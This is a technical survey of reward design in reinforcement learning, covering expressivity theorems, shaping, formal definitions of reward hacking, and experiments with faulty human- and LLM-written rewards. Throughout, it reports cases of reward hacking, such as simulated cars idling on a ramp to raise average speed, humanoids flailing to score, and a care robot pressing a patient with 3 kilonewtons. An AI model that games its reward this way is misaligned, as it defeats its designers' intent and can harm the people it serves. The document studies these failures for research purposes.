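Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If that is right, every objective has a suitable reward function, however hard it is to find. (The later claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence is a different one.)

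In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis using three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in an attempt). They proved that, under each definition, no Markov reward can capture some tasks. The proof assumes a finite environment and policies that don't act at random, and it doesn't consider how hard a reward is to learn from.

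The main counterexample has only two states and two actions. Imagine a robot that paints first the kitchen and then the hall, each either red or blue, for an owner who wants the rooms to be different colours. K(red) is the reward for painting the kitchen red, H(blue) the reward for painting the hall blue, and so on. Together, the two acceptable results earn

[K(red) + H(blue)] + [K(blue) + H(red)]

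and the two unacceptable results earn

[K(red) + H(red)] + [K(blue) + H(blue)]

Both lines add up the same four numbers, so their totals are equal. The two acceptable results therefore cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting makes no difference, because it shrinks both hall rewards by the same factor.

Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. If the state contains only the agent's position, no Markov reward can make those four policies better than all others.

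The designer can solve the painting problem by including the kitchen's colour in the state and giving a reward of 1 for painting the hall the other colour. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, report that Abel and others later also resolved the two-state counterexample by constructing a better state. The obstacle in such cases is information missing from the state, which a designer can often add.

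To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward function could express, and this happened more often when the policies within a set differed more. But random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people care about, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real designer would have this problem.

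*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that Abel and colleagues gave counterexamples but no necessary and sufficient conditions for a task to be expressible. But they did give an efficient algorithm that checks any particular case and constructs a reward if one exists. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment. For the first type of task, it also needs a list of the acceptable policies, and a designer who could write that list would have little need for reinforcement learning.

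Another of their theorems, which matters more for robots, shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where a robot will be used may therefore be unable to write a correct reward for it, even if they know the objective perfectly.

### The axioms a goal must satisfy

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. A history is everything the agent observes and does. They proved that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

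| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of a third outcome doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
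| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that a utility number exists for each whole history. The fifth, which Bowling and colleagues introduced, makes it possible to split that number into rewards for single steps:

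u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor that may vary from step to step. The painting task breaks the fifth axiom, under which an earlier step can weaken a later preference but never reverse it. In that task, a blue hall is better than a red one after a red kitchen but worse after a blue kitchen.

Strict safety limits can violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot should be as fast as possible while keeping its crash risk at or below 1%. Route A takes 10 minutes with a 0.5% risk, and route B takes 5 minutes with a 1.5% risk, so A is better because only A is within the limit. Now suppose a road closure forces the robot onto route C half the time, which takes 20 minutes and has no risk. The plan to use A then averages 15 minutes with a 0.25% risk, and the plan to use B averages 12.5 minutes with a 0.75%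 risk. Both plans are within the limit, so B is now better. No fixed penalty for crashing can reproduce both preferences. Designers can keep such a limit out of the reward, as Sony did when it gave the table tennis robot Ace a separate planner to prevent collisions.

Aversion to risk causes a different problem, because the best choice can depend on rewards already received. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin and then chooses between 0 and 1, and the designer scores its strategy by the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the coin toss always gives a total of exactly 1, for a score of 1. A Markov reward can produce this better strategy only if the state records the first reward.

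The theorem does not show that human goals satisfy the axioms. Psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices violate them, though Bowling and colleagues reply that behaviour is not the same as the goal behind it. Even when a goal does satisfy the axioms, the theorem guarantees only that a reward function for it exists. An operator of self-driving taxis, for example, still has to decide how much energy or safety to give up to save a minute.

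### Sparse rewards and shaping that cancels out

A reward can express the objective perfectly and still be almost impossible to learn from. Suppose an agent must choose correctly among 4 actions 10 times in a row, any mistake ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the tenth correct choice. An agent acting at random succeeds about once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts. Adding a reward at the halfway point would cut this to about 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts for each half, if the agent could reliably repeat the first half after finding it. With a reward after every correct choice, it would need about 40 attempts in total.

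But extra rewards can also change which policy is best, as the targets in CoastRunners did. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to avoid this in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough estimate of how promising it is. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives an extra reward of

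F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an attempt ends, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the discount shrinks the last term towards zero. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the extra rewards change every policy's return by the same amount and don't change the policies' ranking.

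For a robot in a maze, the potential could be minus the number of squares to the exit. Without discounting, each step closer adds 1 to the reward and each step away subtracts 1, so going round in circles earns nothing overall. If steps away had no penalty, the robot could collect rewards forever by walking back and forth. The drone Swift's progress reward works in nearly the same way, although it leaves out the discount factor γ.

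Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form will change the best policy in some environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular environment, which is consistent with OpenAI's success at Dota 2 using shaped rewards that didn't meet the condition exactly.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but a misleading potential can still slow learning. The ideal potential is the highest return the agent can expect from each state, though a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task. With this potential, the agent only needs to look one step ahead, because a best action has an expected combined reward of 0 and any worse action has a negative one.

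### The same behaviour from a bad reward and from bad learning

When an agent behaves badly, the reward is not always the cause. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool, demonstrates this on a grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in one corner and earns 10 for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. It loses 0.1 for any other step, and the discount factor is 0.95. Falling into a pit ends the attempt, and the nearest pit is four steps away. The agent normally loses 10 for falling in, but the user can change this to a positive reward.

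With a pit reward of 5, the return from walking straight into the pit is

0.95³ × 5 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.0

The same calculation gives 6.38 for the goal, so the goal is still the better choice. The pit becomes better only when its reward exceeds 7.774.

| Pit reward | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | Best policy | What the agent learned in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.0 | 6.38 | Go to the goal | Fall into a pit, ten times |
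| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Fall into the pit | Fall into a pit, ten times |

At +20 the reward is wrong, and a better learner would also fall into a pit because that is the best policy. At +5 the problem is in the learning. The agent falls into a pit early, which ends the attempt, so it rarely gets far enough to learn that the goal is worth more. Potential-based shaping might help at +5 by drawing the agent towards the goal. It couldn't help at +20, because it doesn't change which policy is best.

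Jueng admits first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking. An exact calculation of the best policy settled the question. That calculation is easy for 25 squares but impossible for StarCraft II or a humanoid robot, so a designer who sees bad behaviour in tasks of that size often can't tell whether to change the reward or train the agent better.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy reward can never make the true outcome worse. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

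J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁(π) is the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) is its expected return under the proxy. The two reward functions are unhackable if switching from one policy to another never raises J₂ while lowering J₁.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more than another while being worth less to the owner.

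The proxy that ignores the kitchen is safe only if the robot's policy is fixed, so that it either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose the robot can also act at random. One policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, so it earns 0.6 under both the proxy and the owner's true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time, so it earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. This proxy is now hackable too, because switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one.

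Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy and every slight adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two sets of weights rank the policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same sum, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other.

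Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help, because slight changes to a good policy leave it nearly as good. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this second result. The result fails if the policies differ in only one respect, so that their visit counts all lie on a single line.

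The 2026 paper also extends the idea to simulators. Even with a perfect reward, a simulator and the real world may rank two policies in opposite orders, and the paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. For a finite set, some meaningfully different proxy reward is guaranteed to be unhackable, but there is no similar guarantee for simulators. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before the mistakes exceed a chosen size. These results help explain why roboticists still need to test on hardware even when the reward is right.

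These theorems prove that a pair of wrongly ranked policies exists, but not that training will find one. Some pairs are harmless. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot could in principle solve climate change while washing the dishes badly, but nobody expects training on dishes to lead there. Their definition also treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster. They recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

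### What happens to features the reward leaves out

The harm a proxy reward can do depends partly on what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in the reward. Resources are limited, so improving one feature eventually means giving up some of another.

In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no feature can fall below zero. One possible course of training looks like this:

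| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises all the way, but the true value rises and then falls below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the true value can fall without limit, whichever features the designer includes in the proxy. The theorem requires that more of any feature is better and uses up more resources, and that the system keeps increasing the proxy towards its maximum. Moving far enough in any direction must also make the world either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be the case when each feature has diminishing returns. Finally, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low.

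The last condition helps explain why omissions from the reward did little damage in many games. AlphaStar's reward counted only victory, and nothing else in a StarCraft match mattered to its designers. A recommendation system, however, can affect people's lives in many ways that its designers care about but don't measure.

The same model suggests two remedies. If the system can hold the omitted features constant, every gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this is difficult when nobody has listed those features. Alternatively, a person can keep updating the proxy to include whichever features currently matter most. This works as long as the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't reduce an omitted feature without gaining anything in return.

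### Proxies that work until a policy optimises them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that the definition of unhackability is too strict to be useful, since almost no real proxy meets it. They argue that designers choose proxies that work for ordinary behaviour. They define a good proxy as one that has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that occur under some base policy, such as normal human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy.

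They demonstrate this in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds correlated with shorter commutes under human-like driving. Once the researchers trained a policy to maximise average speed, the correlation no longer held, and commutes became longer than under the base policy. The robot vacuum from the beginning of this report would fail in the same way, because grams of dust are a good measure of cleaning only until the robot learns to tip out its bin. The chip proxy cost may be a milder case, since it predicts timing poorly among layouts that are already good.

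Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a designer can prevent this by penalising the policy for straying from the base policy. The penalty depends on a quantity called the χ² divergence, which compares how the two policies divide their time among states and actions:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

Here μ(s, a) is the share of time that the new policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ_base(s, a) is the same share for the base policy. If the two policies behave identically, χ² is 0. If a vacuum normally spends 0.1% of its time tipping out its bin and a new policy spends 50%, dividing the rest of its time in the same proportions as before, χ² is about 249.

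A bound on the true reward then follows from the definition of correlation:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations. With r = 0.5 and χ² = 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.13, but a proxy gain of 0.4 does not guarantee any true gain. A policy can safely move further from the base policy when the correlation is stronger.

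Developers of language models already use a related penalty, but it compares the probabilities of actions, not the states the actions lead to. It can therefore miss a small change in actions that greatly changes the outcome, such as a slight change in steering that puts a car in a completely different place. In tests on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues found that their state-based penalty prevented reward hacking more effectively.

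### Applying the proofs to real tasks

To use this bound, a designer has to know r, which means measuring the true objective on at least a sample of ordinary behaviour. This is easy in a traffic simulator but very hard for something like the well-being of a community. The penalty can also rule out good strategies that are unusual.

All of these results assume that the objective stays the same. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) studies prediction systems whose objective might change. He proves that, under certain conditions, training the system only for accuracy and applying the user's preferences afterwards is at least as good as building them into training. Building them in can blur distinctions that a later user needs. But the advantage of training only for accuracy can disappear if people find it too hard to turn the predictions into decisions,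 and the main theorem doesn't cover policies that act over many steps.

The largest gap in these proofs is that they don't establish which of the possible policies training will produce. Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring hackability by the probability that a learner will encounter wrongly ranked policies, instead of asking only whether such policies exist. That probability depends on the learner, its starting point and how long it trains, so researchers have to estimate it by experiment.

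## Experiments in which the reward or its designer is the variable

To learn how often training exploits a faulty reward, researchers have written faulty rewards on purpose and trained policies on them. They have also kept the task fixed and compared rewards written by experienced people, by people with a checking tool and by language models. Nearly all of these experiments use simulators, where researchers can usually measure the true objective as well as the reward.

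### Nine rewards with known faults

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine proxy rewards, each with a known fault, for four simulated tasks. They trained policies on each proxy, then scored the policies on the reward they had defined as true. To vary the agents' capability, they changed the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

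The proxies had three kinds of fault. Some measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights. Some measured the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Others had the wrong scope, measuring only part of the area that matters. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
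|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Quantity | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID-19 rules | Counts health costs too little | Weights | No |
| COVID-19 rules | Ignores political cost | Quantity | Yes, abruptly |
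| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalises jerky movement too little | Weights | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalises shooting | Quantity | No |
| Insulin dosing | Counts health risk, not expense | Quantity | Yes, without a sudden shift |

The clearest case is the average-speed proxy, which Laidlaw and colleagues later used to test their penalty. The policy controls cars trying to join a highway full of simulated human drivers. Policies with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 19 cars drive at 30 metres per second while one stands still on the ramp, for an average of 28.5. If the last car merges and all 20 slow to 27, the average falls to 27, so the reward is higher when that car stays on the ramp.

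In four of the nine cases, the behaviour changed suddenly once the networks passed a certain size. The proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning, so these cases fail the fourth condition, that reward errors become visible before they do harm.

The COVID-19 and insulin results are weaker evidence of harm. In a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas, the larger networks tightened restrictions before infections visibly rose, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resent rules they see no reason for. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the researchers' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of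 insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the safer treatment still cost more overall. Many patients would still choose it, and whether it counts as reward hacking depends on whose objective the designer treats as the true one.

Some faulty proxies did no harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But a few agents found a bug that holds the plane at the start of the level, where it can survive without flying. With the other Riverraid proxy, using larger networks did no harm, but training for longer, another way to increase capability, eventually lowered the true reward.

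Five failures out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail, because the researchers chose the faults. A more useful finding is that the failures were hard to predict. In most cases the proxy had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, even for policies that were already exploiting the proxy. Only the average-speed proxy for merging correlated negatively.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. The best result was 89%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

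### Thirty designers and one small grid

Designers also write faulty rewards by accident. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to write a reward for the hungry and thirsty creature from Singh and colleagues' experiments. The creature lived for 200 steps, and the objective was to maximize the number of steps in which it was not hungry. Participants set a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

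The participants were 17 PhD students and seven advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. They qualified as experts if they had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. The first 12 struggled with a 36-square grid, so the researchers cut it to 16 squares for the rest.

Of the 30 rewards, 25 made the right behaviour the best policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Each reward was supposed to work for any placement, so 16 participants (53%) had failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues checked this by calculating a near-optimal policy for each reward, which rules out weak learning as the explanation.

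The usual cause was ranking situations by how good they seemed, which 83% of participants described doing. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 a step, even though being neither hungry nor thirsty has the highest reward. If the food is nine steps away, walking there earns at most 2.7, and eating earns about 10 before thirst returns. Walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. The round trip therefore earns at most about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

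Ninety-seven percent of the participants shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain objective. For two of the four algorithms the researchers later tested, the plain objective was the best of 107 rewards participants had written.

Booth and colleagues also asked whether participants had overfitted their rewards by tuning them to one algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least for the easier placements, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's discarded reward kept the creature fed for about 138,000 steps during training with an algorithm called DDQN, compared with about 1,000 for the reward they submitted.

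This test probably exaggerates the problem. Participants tried about four rewards each, so with three algorithms there were roughly nine chances for a discarded reward to do better than the chosen one. A larger computational experiment avoids this by ranking 5,196 rewards by how well a simple algorithm did with each, then changing one setting and ranking them again. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.07. Ranking the participants' 107 rewards under different algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

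Those rankings count performance during training, so a reward that leads to slow learning ranks low even if the final policy is good. They still cast doubt on a common kind of comparison, in which researchers tune a reward for their own algorithm and then test a rival on the same reward. The rival may lose only because nobody tuned a reward for it.

### How Eureka writes a reward

*Eureka* hands the trial and error to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The procedure has five steps:

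1. The program gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. The code shows which quantities, such as joint angles or fingertip positions, a reward can use.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
3. The program trains a policy on each reward that runs without errors.
4. A fitness function scores the policies, and the program keeps the reward that produced the best one.
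5. GPT-4 receives that reward and a written summary of how each of its terms changed during training, then writes 16 revised versions.

The program repeats this for five rounds and runs the whole search five times, so it can train up to 400 policies for one task. Writing many versions at once also protects against coding mistakes. If half of GPT-4's attempts failed to run, all 16 would fail only about once in 65,000 rounds.

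The summary in the fifth step matters because the fitness score alone can't show which part of a reward is at fault. In one published example, a robot hand has to turn an object, and GPT-4's first reward increased with the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand could gain reward by keeping its fingers away. The revised version replaced this with a term that shrinks as the distance grows, and also penalized spinning the object too fast.

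The developers tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They say it outperformed expert human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, it matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another. That is 83% of the 29 tasks, so the reported figure seems to count ties as wins. The developers used training settings that others had tuned for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But the comparison doesn't show what a human expert could have written after seeing the results of 400 training runs.

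Eureka also relies on the fitness function in step 4, which came with the benchmark. For the 20 two-handed tasks, this function simply tested whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator can run that test because it has the exact position of every object. Eureka therefore turns an existing measure of success, which is good but sparse, into a reward that a robot can learn from.

### Extending the search to real robots and racing

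*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* summarises two later systems that changed what the search optimises and who or what judges the results. DrEureka (2024) adapts Eureka for policies that will run on real robots. It also instructs the language model to aim for stable, smooth motion. Once it has a reward, it varies each physical property in the simulator, such as friction, to find the range in which the policy still works. The language model then proposes ranges for domain randomisation within those limits. The researchers make the final comparison of the resulting policies on the robot, which exposes some errors that the simulator would miss.

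The 2025 study on Gran Turismo, the game in which Sony's Sophy beat champion drivers, removed the fitness function from the search. A language model writes the reward terms from a description of what the agent can observe and do. After training, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes pairs of video clips of the trained agents, and a language model picks the better driver in each pair. The program turns these choices into a ranking, and a person comments on the top-ranked agent before the next round.

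To save training time, the system first checks whether each new reward agrees with the earlier choices and trains only with the rewards that agree most. Comparisons replace a numerical measure of good driving and may be easier to make, but any mistakes in the model's judgement can carry over into the search.

### Six automated methods under the same conditions

By 2026 there were many such systems, but their developers had tested them with different language models, tasks and training budgets. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a benchmark called BIRD to compare them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports results for six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. For five of the methods, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight rewards a round for five rounds. For the sixth, CARD, it wrote one reward at a time, so CARD used about a tenth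 as much training.

The six methods performed similarly. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones, did best overall. It fell behind only on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, where RDA beat it. RDA was the only method that ranked rewards with a vision-language model instead of the benchmark's score.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

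- keeping the saved policy that earned the most under its own reward, even if it wasn't the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by whether their policies succeeded at the task
- showing the language model the last four exchanges of the search

The other 26, including many of the researchers' own ideas, had small or uncertain effects. In 30 tests at the usual 95% level, about one choice would appear helpful by chance, so one of the four may not hold up. But a few simple changes did improve results when combined. The researchers altered RDA one choice at a time, tried 24 versions on four tasks and stopped at one they call ERA-U. They made a second version, ERA-S, by ranking the rewards with the benchmark's own reward. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and the order was the same without the tasks they had used for development.

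With a budget of 16 rewards, using feedback to revise them over several rounds was no clearly better or worse than writing all 16 at once on seven of ten Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm opens drawers or moves objects. Revision helped on three of the harder tasks. Over five rounds, the best reward moved significantly closer to the one written by the benchmark's designers in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and further away in ten. Similarity to the designers' reward was also a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy performed. As in Singh and colleagues' experiments, a reward could lead to success without resembling the measure of success.

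### High scores for the wrong behaviour

All these comparisons depend on the benchmark scores, so the BIRD researchers checked the scores against human judgement. The only raters, two of the paper's authors, watched 257 clips of trained policies and scored how fully each one completed its task. For most clips they also scored how natural the movement looked. They didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they did know the purpose of the study.

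| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters scored policies too highly when the robot arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. HumanoidBench's reward combines an appropriate posture, forward speed and low effort, and policies could score too highly on it by flailing forwards in a way that neither rater regarded as walking. The Assistax figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval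 from 0.00 to 0.76, and the HumanoidBench figure covers only two tasks.

Of the 67 HumanoidBench policies in the clips, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward supplied with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether the training method was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much as the learned policies, so the problem is the reference reward.

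In the worst Assistax example, a scratching policy pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of a 300-kilogram object, and still scored well on the reference reward. It scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents the patient's preferences. The simulator had measured the force correctly, but the search was using a reward that allowed such force.

Two raters are too few to establish what people in general consider natural. On the clips that both rated, their scores had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Still, few people would say that a robot hopping backwards is walking properly, and the 3-kilonewton reading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

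### Faults in the rewards that language models write

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models, mainly Claude Haiku 4.5, to write shaping rewards for small grid worlds where an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They found two common faults in the reward code. One is reward flooding, in which the intermediate rewards add up to so much that the agent can score well without finishing. The other is an error about the environment, in which the code relies on a wrong interpretation of the data it receives or the actions available.

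Rewards that the model wrote in one try sometimes led to worse results than no shaping. In LavaGap, where the agent must get past lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and 38% with the model's reward.

The researchers then let the model correct its mistakes in up to three rounds of revision. After a short training run, a program checked for warning signs, such as an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%, and sent the model a description of the likely fault. On a task with a key and a locked door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. On a harder task, it rose from 31% with a single attempt to 87%, although results varied greatly between runs.

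The diagnosis may not account for much of the gain. A fixed list of common faults, given to the model regardless of what had gone wrong, produced much of the same gain. Wang and colleagues also tested three language models on two tasks, using the same instructions and list for both single-attempt and revised rewards. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the six comparisons showed a reliable benefit from revision. Writing several rewards and choosing the best was also competitive for the same amount of training.

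The warning signs failed on simulated running and hopping. These tasks have no clear point of success, so the program reported faults that weren't there, and the model made its rewards worse in response. Correcting one cause of the false alarms didn't reliably improve running or hopping.

### Checking a reward before training

Training a policy on every candidate is a slow way to find a bad reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient offers a quicker check. An expert watches pairs of recorded attempts and picks the better one in each pair. A program then adds up what each attempt would have earned under the proposed reward and compares the two sets of choices:

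coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward as in the expert's ranking, and Q is the number that have the opposite order. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. If 12 of 15 pairs have the same order and three have the opposite order, with no ties, the coefficient is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for full agreement.

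*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward weights. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. All of them could see which clip the expert chose in each of 15 pairs and compare those choices with the clips' returns under their own weights. Six also received the coefficient every time they changed a weight.

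Policies trained on the rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. People who received the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload. But the groups were tiny, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The second group's figures are consistent with one person whose reward worked almost every time and four whose rewards almost never did. If one more person in that group had written a reward that worked, the gap could have halved.

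*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) warns that the coefficient can mislead a designer if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants. The coefficient is also limited by the range of recorded attempts. If none of the clips shows a car parked on a highway ramp, a reward that favours parking there can still score 1.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used the coefficient to measure how well language models turn written instructions into rewards. They asked Google's Gemini 3 to write rewards for simulated pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving from very detailed descriptions of the objective. These rewards were often no closer to the objective than ones the model wrote with no description of it.

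Their alternative is to have a judge compare imagined outcomes. In the pandemic task, the judge might choose between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under lighter rules. A program learns the weights of the reward from these choices, without running the simulator. This produced rewards closer to the objective than direct prompting did, whether the judge was a simulated one that had the correct reward or a language model with written instructions.

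Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculated those coefficients on attempts by agents that were training on the true reward. That training doesn't push agents to exploit faults in the learned reward, so a high coefficient here doesn't show that the learned reward would still work if an agent were trained to maximise it. Pan and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their proxies correlated well with the true reward and still failed.

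### What automation leaves to a judge

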